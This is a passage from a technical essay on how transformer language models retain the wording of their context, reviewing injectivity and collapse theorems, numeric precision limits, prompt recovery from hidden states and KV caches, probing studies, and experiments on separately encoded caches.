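A year earlier, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had proved a result in *Transformers need glasses!* that seems to show the opposite. They compared a sequence ending in some token with the same sequence plus one more copy of that token, such as a row of 1s and the same row with an extra 1. As the sequences grow, the two last-token states become arbitrarily close. They call this representational collapse.

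The proof relies on attention scores being bounded. In a long sequence, every entry therefore gets a tiny weight, including the extra copy. Each shared entry gets almost the same weight in both sequences, so the head returns almost the same mixture. The layer adds this mixture to a vector that is the same in both cases, because both sequences end in the same token. The two states thus enter the next layer nearly equal, and the argument repeats there.

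This is compatible with injectivity because the distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it, as 1/n does. But to count the ones correctly, a model must give different answers for the two states. Once the gap is too small for the number format to represent, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

Barbero and colleagues assume that the effect of position fades with distance. Without that assumption the attention weights need not converge, and the researchers give a pair of alternating score patterns whose weights stay far apart at any length. The effect of rotary encoding doesn't fade with distance, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a model like Google's Gemma 7B, but they measured the collapse there too. With a row of identical digits, the gap between the two states was near the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. As with the repeated *the*, this is probably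 because it hardly matters how a head distributes its weight among identical tokens, so one more copy changes only the small share that goes to the rest of the prompt. Varied digits delayed the collapse, and a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

The same paper also proves a limit on how strongly the final state can respond to a change in one input token. The response is at most a constant times a sum over all the routes by which the token's information can travel up the layers to the last position, with each route weighted by the attention along it. In a two-layer model with five tokens, the first token's information can travel through any of five positions, and the fifth's only through its own. The resulting loss is called over-squashing, a term from research on networks that pass messages along graphs. It is consistent with a test in which Gemini 1.5, then Google's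 leading model, was asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero. From about 300 digits it began to answer *one*, but it did much better when the zero came first.

The derivation treats attention weights as if they did not depend on the input, which is a large simplification because attention is meant to select by content. A limit on the response also doesn't show how much of it a trained model achieves. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) lets the weights depend on the input and proves a tight bound for a fixed transformer, in which no entry at position j can receive more attention than some constant divided by j. The constant can be very large, so a given context window may be too short for the bound to have much effect. For example, a head that can give the right entry a lead of 11.5 in attention score has a constant of about 100,000, and the bound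 barely restricts that head in a context of 100,000 tokens.

### Different, and the same after rounding

A toy example shows how both theorems hold at once. Suppose a head weights every entry equally, and its input is one zero followed by n ones. It returns the average, n/(n + 1), which is different for every n, so the head is injective on these sequences. But between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so storing the averages in that format rounds some of them to the same value.

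| Sequence | Exact average | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| one zero, 10 ones | 0.90909… | 0.91015625 |
| one zero, 11 ones | 0.91666… | 0.91796875 |
| one zero, 100 ones | 0.99009… | 0.98828125 |
| one zero, 101 ones | 0.99019… | 0.98828125 |
| one zero, 600 ones | 0.99833… | 1 |
| 600 ones, no zero | 1 | 1 |

The averages for 100 and 101 ones differ by about 0.0001, a fortieth of the spacing between numbers in the format, and they are stored as the same number. With 600 ones, the stored average is the same as it would be without the zero.

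The outcome depends on how the network represents the quantity. If the head returned the share of zeros, 1/(n + 1), the values for 100 and 101 ones would be 0.00990 and 0.00980. bfloat16 can distinguish these because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. But each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and a difference of 0.0001 is lost to rounding if it is added to a number near 1. A trained model can preserve a distinction by giving it a large effect or its own direction, but nothing forces it to do so for distinctions that its training text rarely needed.

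The last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format, and a token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits to specify. From 3,863 tokens upwards there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state, however the model is trained. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and natural language needs far fewer bits per token, so real documents of that length needn't share a state. The cache avoids this limit because it holds over a million bits for every token. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) applies similar counting to generation and finds that, in finite precision, a prompt of fixed length can lead to only finitely many different outputs. That number grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, so this limit alone doesn't prevent a model from repeating a document it has been given.

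Von Strauss proves that a set of states stays distinct under any disturbance, such as rounding, that is smaller than half the distance between the two closest states. On a sample of up to 100,000 texts, rounding the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to 8 bits merged none of them, while rounding to 4 bits merged 1,713 pairs. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in the same model typically came from texts that differed only in newlines at the end, which is nearly the same as the pair in the collapse theorem.

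### Determined is not the same as readable

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe (a small classifier trained to read a fact off a model's vectors) fails, missing information is not the reason. This holds in exact arithmetic, but it doesn't imply that the model can use the information.

Encryption with a fixed key is also injective, but the encrypted text is useless to someone without the key. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that, for language models, injectivity guarantees that recovery has one correct answer, but that answer is difficult to compute. Outside algorithms that compute it, such as the SIPIT method of Nikolaou and colleagues, repeatedly run the model on candidate tokens and compare the results. An attention head cannot run such a search because it makes only one comparison and one weighted sum.

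The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random parameters. Such a network keeps the lease in its final state just as a trained network does, but can't answer questions about it. Injectivity therefore can't explain why one model quotes accurately and another doesn't.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows a similar gap between what text can be recovered in principle and what search methods recover in practice, but from a model's output instead of its stored state. A model was given a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and then continued number sequences. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the original instruction is the unique best fit to the statistics of the output, so the numbers determine its wording. Seven established search methods never produced a prompt that named the animal. The paper's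 new method did so in 18 of 20 runs, but its prompts only approximated the instruction.

The theorem shows that a standard transformer's stored state doesn't discard the wording of the text, which removes one argument for the memory view. It supports the rereading view less than it may seem to, because a person who looks back at a page can read what is there, and the theorem doesn't cover whether the model can read the wording from its stored state.

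### When the state has a fixed size

Some newer models replace part of their attention with layers that don't store an entry for each token. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, has 24 layers. According to *KV cache & hybrid attention*, an online tutorial about the model, six use ordinary attention and 18 use a form of linear attention. Each linear-attention layer stores 16 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, which take up 512 kilobytes however long the text is.

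Fixed size alone doesn't spoil injectivity. The last-token state in the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also has a fixed size, and in exact arithmetic even one real number has enough digits to spell out a library. Size matters once precision is finite, so the sum is worth doing:

- The 18 states hold 18 × 524,288 bytes, or about 75.5 million bits.
- A full window of 262,144 tokens at 18 bits each, enough for a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, needs about 4.7 million bits.

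Together, the layers' states could hold the whole text sixteen times. A single layer's state has 4.2 million bits, slightly too few to hold the text once. The model as a whole therefore has enough raw capacity, but it is unclear how much of that capacity a lookup can use.

In the simplest form of linear attention, a head multiplies each value by its key to get a table and adds all the tables together:

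S = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ

A lookup multiplies this sum by a query and returns Σⱼ (kⱼ·q) vⱼ, a weighted mixture of values as in ordinary attention, but without the exponential that lets a good match outweigh the rest. Suppose the keys are unrelated vectors of length 1. In 128 dimensions, their dot products are typically about 0.09. A query identical to one stored key therefore retrieves the right value with weight 1, plus a small amount of every other value. With 128 other entries, these small amounts add up to a vector about as long as the right value, and with 10,000, to one about nine times as long.

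Qwen's layers use a better rule, which the tutorial gives as

S ← gS + β(v − gSk)kᵀ

The head first computes what the table would return for the new key, then writes only the correction. If g and β are both 1 and the key has length 1, the table afterwards returns exactly v for that key. The write still changes what the table returns for every older key that is not at right angles to the new one. A table of this shape is determined by what it returns for 128 independent keys, so one head can return at most 128 arbitrary values exactly. All 288 heads together could return 36,864, about a seventh of the tokens in a full window. The limit is less strict in practice, because a later layer may only need to identify which token a noisy value resembles most, and one value can encode several tokens. However, the model would have to learn this packing and the queries that unpack it.

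The head forgets by multiplying everything written earlier by a factor g, which lies between 0 and 1. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 255/256. A head that applied it at every token would halve its old contents every 177 tokens, and the format has no value between 255/256 and 1. Software can avoid this limit by computing g in 32 bits. The model can also set a different g at each token, so it may retain a passage for a long time if nothing triggers forgetting. But it sets g before the question arrives, whereas an ordinary layer keeps all its entries and the later query selects among them.

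Forgetting in these layers need not mean that the model has lost the text, because the six ordinary layers still store keys and values for every token. At the full window, these keys and values take up 3.2 gigabytes, compared with 9.4 megabytes for the other 18 layers. The first of the six is the network's fourth layer, so its keys and values are computed after three layers of linear attention have added their results to each embedding. This model therefore has no counterpart to Llama's first-layer values, which encode tokens one by one.

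## Experiments that recover the text from the stored state

The injectivity theorem doesn't establish how far apart a real model keeps the states of two ordinary texts, or how much work it takes to turn a state back into words. Researchers have measured both on trained models. They have also trained probes to find which facts about a text are easy to read from the vectors. The probe results are more directly relevant to a running model, which can't do a long search to recover the text.

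### Searching for two texts with the same state

Nikolaou and colleagues followed their proof with a search for collisions. They drew 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, two large general text collections and a collection of Python code, and recorded the hidden state at the last position of each. They then compared every pair of prompts, about 5 billion in total. They counted two prompts as a collision if their hidden states were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any layer of any model. The table gives the smallest distance between two prompts in three small open models.

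| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

Even the smallest figure is a thousand times the threshold. The increase with depth is harder to interpret, because the vectors may get longer as the layers add to them, and these distances don't adjust for length.

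Two prompts drawn at random usually differ in almost every word, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested prompts more likely to collide. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. But these prompts differ in their final token, whose embedding feeds directly into the state being compared. Neither search covered long prompts that differ only far from the end, such as two leases with one different number many pages back. According to the over-squashing argument, the states of such prompts should be the closest together.

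They also rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and still found no collisions. This doesn't conflict with the 1,713 pairs that merged in von Strauss's test, because von Strauss rounded the hidden states. A model with 4-bit weights still computes its hidden states in a finer format.

### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

SIPIT, the recovery program that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote, needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden state at every position. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting a hidden state, so once the program has recovered the earlier tokens, the only unknown at each new position is the token there.

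Their example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the prompt *a b*. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that the stored states are (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9). The program runs the model on each candidate and compares the results:

| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| *b* | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.9) |
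| *c* | (−0.5, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.5) |

At position 1, only *a* reproduces the stored state. The program keeps *a*, runs the model on *a a*, *a b* and *a c*, and finds that only *a b* matches the second stored state. The state for *b* differs between the two columns because in one of them *b* follows *a*. The program therefore can't prepare a single dictionary in advance, as it could for first-layer values, and has to run the model again on the recovered text followed by each candidate token.

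This takes at most six trials, although there are nine possible prompts. The gap grows quickly with prompt length. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, while there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90 of them meaningful text and 10 random tokens. The program recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. A brute-force version that tried candidates in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. SIPIT is faster because it chooses which candidates to try first using gradients, which indicate how to change the input to bring the computed state closer to the stored one. On Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried an average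 of 0.21 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 270 candidates, per position.

This result is weaker than the theorem, which concerns the last position's state alone. SIPIT uses each state only to identify the token at its own position, and the state was computed starting from that token's embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. But the KV cache also has entries for every position, so SIPIT's setting is close to what a running model stores.

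*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* examined where searches for the original text go wrong. Its program replaces the unknown token's embedding with a free vector and adjusts that vector until the model's state matches the stored one. It then tests real tokens, starting with the one whose embedding is nearest to the vector. Using last-layer states from GPT-2 for ten-token prompts, the program exactly recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts when it could test up to 2,000 tokens per position. With up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5 per cent.

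Most of the errors involved common function words, such as *of* and *the*, whose embeddings lie close together. The program could detect its mistakes without the original text, because after a wrong token the recomputed states no longer matched the stored ones. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a successful run. The stored states therefore did distinguish the right token from the wrong one, but the search failed to find it. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT made no errors and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 seconds or more for this method.

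### Reading tokens off the cache with one matrix

SIPIT may run the whole model hundreds of times to identify one token. A decoder that multiplies a stored vector by one matrix better indicates what attention can read from that vector, because attention heads also use matrix multiplication.

In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) built a decoder to recover tokens from cached vectors. They were working on a way to pass a conversation from one model to another without encoding it again. For each layer, they fitted a matrix that turns a cached vector into an estimate of the token's embedding, then picked the vocabulary entry with the nearest embedding. They tested the decoder on tokens left out of the fit.

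The main example, Kimi-VL-A3B, uses multi-head latent attention and caches 576 numbers per token in each layer. The decoder recovered the right token from the first layer every time, including tokens that never appeared in the fitting data, as the first-layer formula predicts. Accuracy was 97.5 per cent in the second layer and 93.4 per cent in the third. Across all the models tested, accuracy in deeper layers was typically between 50 and 80 per cent, dipped in the middle of the stack, and never fell below 20 per cent.

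With more than 160,000 tokens to choose from, 20 per cent is far above chance, but it is too low for quoting a contract accurately. Kvedaras and Rasymas regard the figures as lower bounds because the simple decoder handles each vector separately and ignores the neighbouring words, which often leave only a few plausible tokens.

Kvedaras and Rasymas's translation experiments show how much the form of the information can matter. They used a set of linear maps to convert Kimi-VL's cache into the format of Kimi-Linear, a model that keeps much of its context in tables of fixed size. Kimi-Linear then had to use the converted cache to give a six-digit access code from a text of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. It got about 60 per cent of the digits right but gave the exact code in only 9 of 100 cases. The converted cache apparently let it find the right place in the text but not recover the exact tokens.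 When a program also read each token's identity from the first-layer vectors of the same Kimi-VL cache and supplied it to the maps, exact recall rose to 99 of 100.

The original cache contained everything necessary in both cases, and Kimi-VL answered all 100 correctly from it. The conversion caused the loss, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary models misquote. It does show that vectors can preserve the gist of a passage well enough for the reading model to find it, without preserving the wording in a form that the model can copy. The problem also depended on the kind of model, since linear maps alone kept recall exact between two Qwen3 models with ordinary keys and values, in texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

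A stored cache therefore needs the same privacy protection as the prompt itself, as Kvedaras and Rasymas conclude. Scrambling the cache may not be enough. Yi and colleagues recovered the tokens of 3,000 real user prompts from scrambled caches, and they recommend authenticated encryption instead.

### Words built from several tokens

Earlier work on how models handle words split by the tokenizer may explain the mid-stack dip. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies a vector by a matrix to get one score for each possible answer. They trained a separate probe for every layer and each of five targets: the token at the position itself, the one after it and the three before it.

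Llama 2 splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. At the last piece of such words, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify the preceding pieces, and even the last piece itself, as the vector passed through the early layers. The same happened at the end of names, such as *Wars* in *Star Wars*, but not at their earlier tokens or at other tokens in general. Feucht and colleagues called this token erasure and proposed that the network replaces the pieces with one representation of the whole word or name, as though it had a second, implicit vocabulary of larger units.

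To test this, they searched 500 Wikipedia articles for token sequences with a strong erasure effect. In Llama 2 7B, 44.9 per cent of the roughly 1,800 sequences were multi-token words or named entities, compared with 5 per cent of about 900 in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large and so splits fewer words, and many of its sequences were longer phrases or bits of code. The search also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles. The drop in probe accuracy is clear in both models, but it is a poor way to list the units a model uses.

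Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the merging directly. They split words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer normally keeps whole into two pieces, then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word near the top of the network. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, was 0.91 for *po* + *or*, so the network had largely rebuilt *poor*. For *err* + *or* it was only 0.48.

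They then copied the output of the second layer's attention at *or* from the *poor* run into the *error* run and let the model continue. The final vector moved towards *poor*. Across 6,409 such pairs, the copy closed 53 per cent of the gap on average. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as *folder* and *food*, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent, while copying the output of the feed-forward network closed 53 per cent. In this model, then, attention passes along a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece to form the word. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the feed-forward network had the same roles in twelve models. In those with rotary encoding, the process took one to five layers.

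When the merge fails, the model can misread the text. Llama 2 7B treated *ad* + *vanced* much like the whole word *advanced* and predicted continuations such as *technology*. After *advance* + *d*, it predicted *raft* and *iet*, apparently treating the *d* as the start of a new word. The splits were artificial, and a tokenizer wouldn't normally produce them for a common word.

The token erasure experiment can't find the tokens in a vector and SIPIT recovers all of them, but the results are compatible because the experiments test for different things. Even after a successful merge, the vector for *po* + *or* has a cosine of 0.91 with the vector for the whole word, an angle of about 24 degrees, so the two are clearly different. SIPIT needs only some difference between the candidates' vectors, and it already has the earlier tokens in place. A probe needs one fixed direction for *po* that works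 in every word containing it. A vector can identify *northeastern* without containing a separate, reusable sign for *he*, although anyone with the tokenizer can work out that *northeastern* contains *he*. Feucht and colleagues measured a change in the form of the information, so "erasure" is a misleading name.

The cache also keeps the earlier pieces at their own positions. But when a head in a middle layer matches the end of *northeastern*, the value it retrieves may represent the whole word rather than its pieces, and later layers then have to convert the word back into tokens. This should be easy for familiar words, because the model learned to write them in training. A serial number or an invented surname has no learned unit that its tokens could merge into. Feucht and colleagues tested only known entities, so their results don't show how the vectors represent unfamiliar ones.

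### The letters inside a token

A person can count the *e*s in *lessee* by looking back at the word, but a transformer receives tokens instead of letters, so its ability to spell comes from associations between tokens and letters that it learned in training. These associations might already be part of a token's vector, or the network might have to produce them when a question requires them.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models to spell out single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41 per cent of them without an error, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86 per cent. They then trained classifiers to predict each letter from the token's embedding alone. In three of the four models, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later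 letter and dropped well below the models' own spelling accuracy.

The same kind of classifier, applied to hidden states during the spelling task, became sharply more accurate about 45 per cent of the way up Llama 3 8B and was almost perfect near the top. The top layers are a weak test, because a state there is about to produce the letter as the next token. The rise in the middle is more informative, since it suggests that the network supplies most later letters from its weights while it spells, rather than reading them from the token's embedding.

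Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated the two sources more carefully in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put a word in a sentence without asking anything about it, *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the word's own tokens. They compared these with probes at the end of a prompt such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*. They scored each probe only on words left out of its training, and counted only accuracy above the best they could achieve by predicting from simple properties of the word, such as its length.

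In every model, the probes read a word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter from its own tokens better than the floor. For the last letter, the average margin was 31 percentage points, and 73 per cent of that margin was already present in the embedding. The question added a signal at the answer position, mainly in the upper half of the network, and this signal grew with model size. In the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the last-letter margin was 26 points at the answer position and 31 at the word. In Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was 43 points at the answer position and 34 at the word. The probes couldn't read a word's length from its own tokens better than the floor, but after the question and three worked examples, they read it from the answer position with a margin of 38 points.

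Word length is therefore a small, measured case of the leap-year problem. A linear probe couldn't read the length from the encoding of the word, only from positions after the question. Acharya and colleagues also tested whether placing a question before the word changes how the network encodes it. The last letter became easier to read in all 16 models, but changing *The word* to *In the word* had a similar effect, of two to five points, and a question added nothing measurable beyond that. For spelling, at least, these models didn't encode a word differently in preparation for a question that came before it. The test was narrow, using short English words, and a linear probe could miss a change that other methods would find.

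Hiraoka and Inui report that linear classifiers couldn't extract letters from embeddings at all, so they used small neural networks instead, whereas Acharya and colleagues recovered a good deal of spelling with linear probes. The choice of test words probably explains part of the difference. Hiraoka and Inui used only single-token words, because when a word is split as *token* + *s*, the last token is itself the last letter. Acharya and colleagues included words of several tokens and kept the test words out of the training set, but not the tokens that make them up. They note that a probe could have learned which letter a common ending stands for, so the 73 per cent may overstate how much spelling the embeddings contain.

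Simple properties of words, such as length, can make a probe look better than it is. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that earlier work trained classifiers to tell whether a token contains a given letter without controlling for length, although a ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an *e* than a three-letter one. Acharya and colleagues had the same problem in their first letter-counting task, where a word's length alone predicted the count 44 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Probes beat the baseline in only 2 of the 16 models on that task, but in 14 after the researchers redesigned it to remove such shortcuts.

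### The right value behind a wrong answer

Probes can also recover facts that a model has just got wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, prompts that assign one word to a label, such as *apple* to KEY1, and another word to a second label. Filler text follows each assignment, and the prompt then asks for the word assigned to KEY1. With about 50 possible words, a random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time. To make the task hard, the researchers scattered the wrong word through the filler a dozen times.

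With 256 tokens of filler in each stretch, the model gave the right word in only 20 per cent of 800 prompts. Karim and colleagues took the errors in which it named one of the other candidate words and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer position. The probe recovered the right word 74 per cent of the time from the last layer, compared with 8 per cent from a layer halfway up. With 512 tokens of filler, the model never gave the right word, but the last-layer probe still recovered it in 39 per cent of the errors.

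To express the gap in terms of information, they used a standard inequality due to Robert Fano. If there are M equally likely answers and a guesser is wrong a fraction ε of the time, its guesses carry at least

log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

bits about the answer, where h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether a given guess is right. Picking one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits. If the model's output is restricted to the candidate words, it is right 25.5 per cent of the time, which gives at least 0.6 bits. An accuracy of 74 per cent gives 3.3 bits. The comparison is only a rough guide, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge, because the probe's figure comes from the errors alone.

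The probe read the vector at the answer position, not the stored keys and values at KEY1. In most of these failures, then, attention had already brought information about *apple* forward by the last layer, and the model erred in choosing between candidates rather than in encoding the word or finding it. The probe recovered less when the filler was longer, so some failures at 512 tokens may have started earlier. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was fitted only to failures on this task, while the model's output matrix has to work for every kind of text. Karim and colleagues used artificial prompts designed to mislead, and they leave open whether the same fault explains errors on real documents.

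The 74 per cent shows that the vector contained the information, but not that any part of the model uses the direction the probe found, even when the model answers correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, makes this point about probes in general. A vector may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads.

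Probes can also mislead about which vectors affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with interventions in transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the same positions, yet replacing the vectors there changed the answer.

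## Experiments that change the stored state but not the text

Probes and search programs examine the stored state as the model produced it. In other experiments, researchers alter the state, keep the words the same, and check whether the answers change. This is possible because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so researchers can make different stores from the same words by changing what the network processes before it reaches them. If the context were stored text, all of these stores would work equally well.

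### Why one passage can have two encodings

Suppose a prompt contains a lease followed by an amendment that reads *The period in clause 9 becomes sixty days.* A developer who expects many questions about them might encode each document separately, save both caches and join them when a question arrives. This would save a lot of computation in retrieval systems, which search a collection for relevant passages and put them in the prompt. The joined cache has an entry for every token in the right order, but it differs from the cache produced by encoding the two documents together.

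One difference is that the network has rotated the amendment's keys for positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, although the amendment starts at, say, position 20,000. Because rotations add up, the software can easily fix this by turning each key by the missing angle. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, inserted separately encoded blocks of facts into prompts and compared the model's decisions with those after a full encoding. The decisions matched in 78 per cent of cases with the correction and in 18 per cent without it.

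Rotation can't add attention that was never computed. In a model like Llama, the first layer's values at *clause 9* are the same whether its passage is encoded alone or jointly with the lease. But in a joint encoding, that layer's attention also brings in information from the lease, so the hidden state entering the second layer is different. The second layer computes its keys and values from that state, so they differ too, and the difference carries into later layers. *QCFuse* (2026), a paper on retrieval systems, expresses this as an inequality between the assembled cache and the fully computed one. The assembled cache also has a first token for every passage, and models tend to put spare attention on first tokens.

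None of this affects a passage at the very start of a prompt, because the causal mask keeps its cache exact whatever follows. When Li changed one field in a prompt, the keys and values after the field changed, but those before it did not. Commercial prompt caches therefore require an identical beginning, and developers often move details that change, such as timestamps, to the end.

### Passages encoded apart

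Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, measured how much accuracy drops when separately encoded pieces of context are joined without repairs. They split contexts into equal pieces, had Llama 3.1 8B encode each piece alone with positions starting from zero, and let the question attend to all of them. In the recall tasks, the model had to retrieve an item planted in a long text or in a structured list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with about 4,000 tokens of context.

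| Pieces | Recall of a planted item | Questions about retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint encoding) | 99.9 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 61.5 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| 8 | 25.9 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 49.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 45.0 |

The collapse in recall is surprising because finding a planted item hardly requires links between pieces. Zhang and colleagues traced it to the lookup. Keys from separately encoded pieces were shorter vectors than keys from a joint encoding, especially at the first tokens of each piece. Shorter keys give smaller attention scores, which spread the weights more evenly, so thousands of weak matches together outweigh a good one. In tests of text prediction, the spread of the weights correlated with the model's error at about 0.95.

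They then tried two remedies, and both reduced the losses. One gave every piece the same short opening, and the other restricted each lookup to the two pieces with the highest weights. In preliminary tests, even line breaks worked as the opening. Line breaks contain no information about the other pieces, so part of the damage came from the unfamiliar form of the vectors, not from lost information.

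Joined caches are harder to fix when a question requires combining passages. In *CacheBlend*, Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Cristiano Ronaldo, with one passage about each player. The model answered correctly when it encoded the passages together. When their separate caches were joined, it rambled and didn't reach the answer, even though the positions were right. Yao and colleagues also tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions that need several passages, using F1, which scores word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. Joined caches scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a repaired version, and they fell further behind joint encoding as the number of relevant passages grew.

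The repair recomputes a few tokens so that they attend to the earlier passages. The software runs the first layer on every token and compares the new keys and values with the stored ones. It passes only the tokens that changed most to the next layer, where it narrows the selection again. About 10 to 15 per cent of tokens changed much more than the rest, which makes sense if most words depend little on other passages. With about 15 per cent of tokens recomputed, scores were within 0.03 of those from a full encoding.

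Teng and colleagues instead choose the tokens that receive the most attention from the question. The question determines which tokens the software recomputes, but not their new vectors. The table gives scores on two sets of questions that require several passages to answer, with each passage encoded separately.

| State | Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B, 2WikiMQA | Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA |
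|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoding | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Joined, nothing recomputed | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 15% recomputed, CacheBlend's choice | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 15% recomputed, Teng and colleagues' choice | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The unrepaired join lowered Qwen's score on 2WikiMQA by more than three quarters and Llama's by a third, so the damage depends heavily on the model. CacheBlend's choice of tokens also worked less well here than Yao and colleagues found on their own models, so 15 per cent isn't a dependable figure for the share of tokens a repair needs to recompute. Joint encoding doesn't always score higher than the unrepaired join. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories, Llama scored 0.28 with the unrepaired join and 0.19 with joint encoding.

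Inserting one large block that was encoded in advance can reduce accuracy very little if done carefully. Li had models encode entire conversations, typically about 20,000 tokens long, then rotated the keys to their new positions and inserted the block before each of 1,540 questions. Three Qwen3 models stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their accuracy with a full encoding, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.7 points. Nearly all the material relevant to each question was inside the block.

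Li then tested links that cross a block boundary. In each prompt, one line named the setting that decides a case, and another gave that setting's value. Llama 3.1 8B made the same decision as after a full encoding in 76 per cent of cases when both lines were in one block, but in only 46 per cent when they were in separate blocks. Splitting two unrelated facts lowered agreement by only 4 points, so most of the drop came from the missing link between the lines.

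Splitting stored facts into as many as 16 blocks didn't change Qwen3-4B's decisions in Li's experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that 16 pieces almost eliminated exact recall in Llama 3.1 8B. Li corrected the blocks' positions and asked for a choice between actions instead of an exact string, and both differences probably contributed to the better result.

### A corrected word and an old conclusion

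Li also tested changing a single word in the store. One prompt contains an order's status and the rule that an order may be cancelled only if its status is *pending*. After the model had encoded the prompt, Li changed the status to *shipped* and recomputed the keys and values of that word alone. Models that answered directly still decided as if the order were pending. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the decision after a full re-encoding, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.03. It scored 1 when Li recomputed everything after the status.

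This is because the network had already applied the rule to the status while encoding the later tokens and had stored the conclusion there, mostly at punctuation and line breaks. Li calls these stored conclusions notes. To rule out the possibility that the later tokens held only a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule to reverse the correct decision. Copying the later tokens' vectors from one run into the other transferred the whole decision, and copying the changed word's vectors transferred none of it. In three models, the eight most influential later positions carried 74 to 79 per cent of the decision, while eight random ones carried at most 3.5 per cent.

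The architecture allows an incorrect invoice total to leave a sign of the error in the stored state. Li's result is a measured case of this kind of stored inference. It also shows that a model may rely on the inference and hardly use the words behind it, whereas a person who looked back at the page would see the word *shipped*.

However, Qwen3-8B always reached the new decision from the one-word correction when it wrote out its reasoning first, and never when it answered directly. Written reasoning gives the model new queries, which can look up the status again. The dependence on later tokens was also weaker when the task required little more than the status itself. An ordinary run never produces Li's mixed store, because the status and the conclusion come from the same text. The experiment therefore identifies the entries that a direct answer depends on, but it doesn't show that models routinely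 overlook words in an unedited prompt.

### Removing old text from the cache

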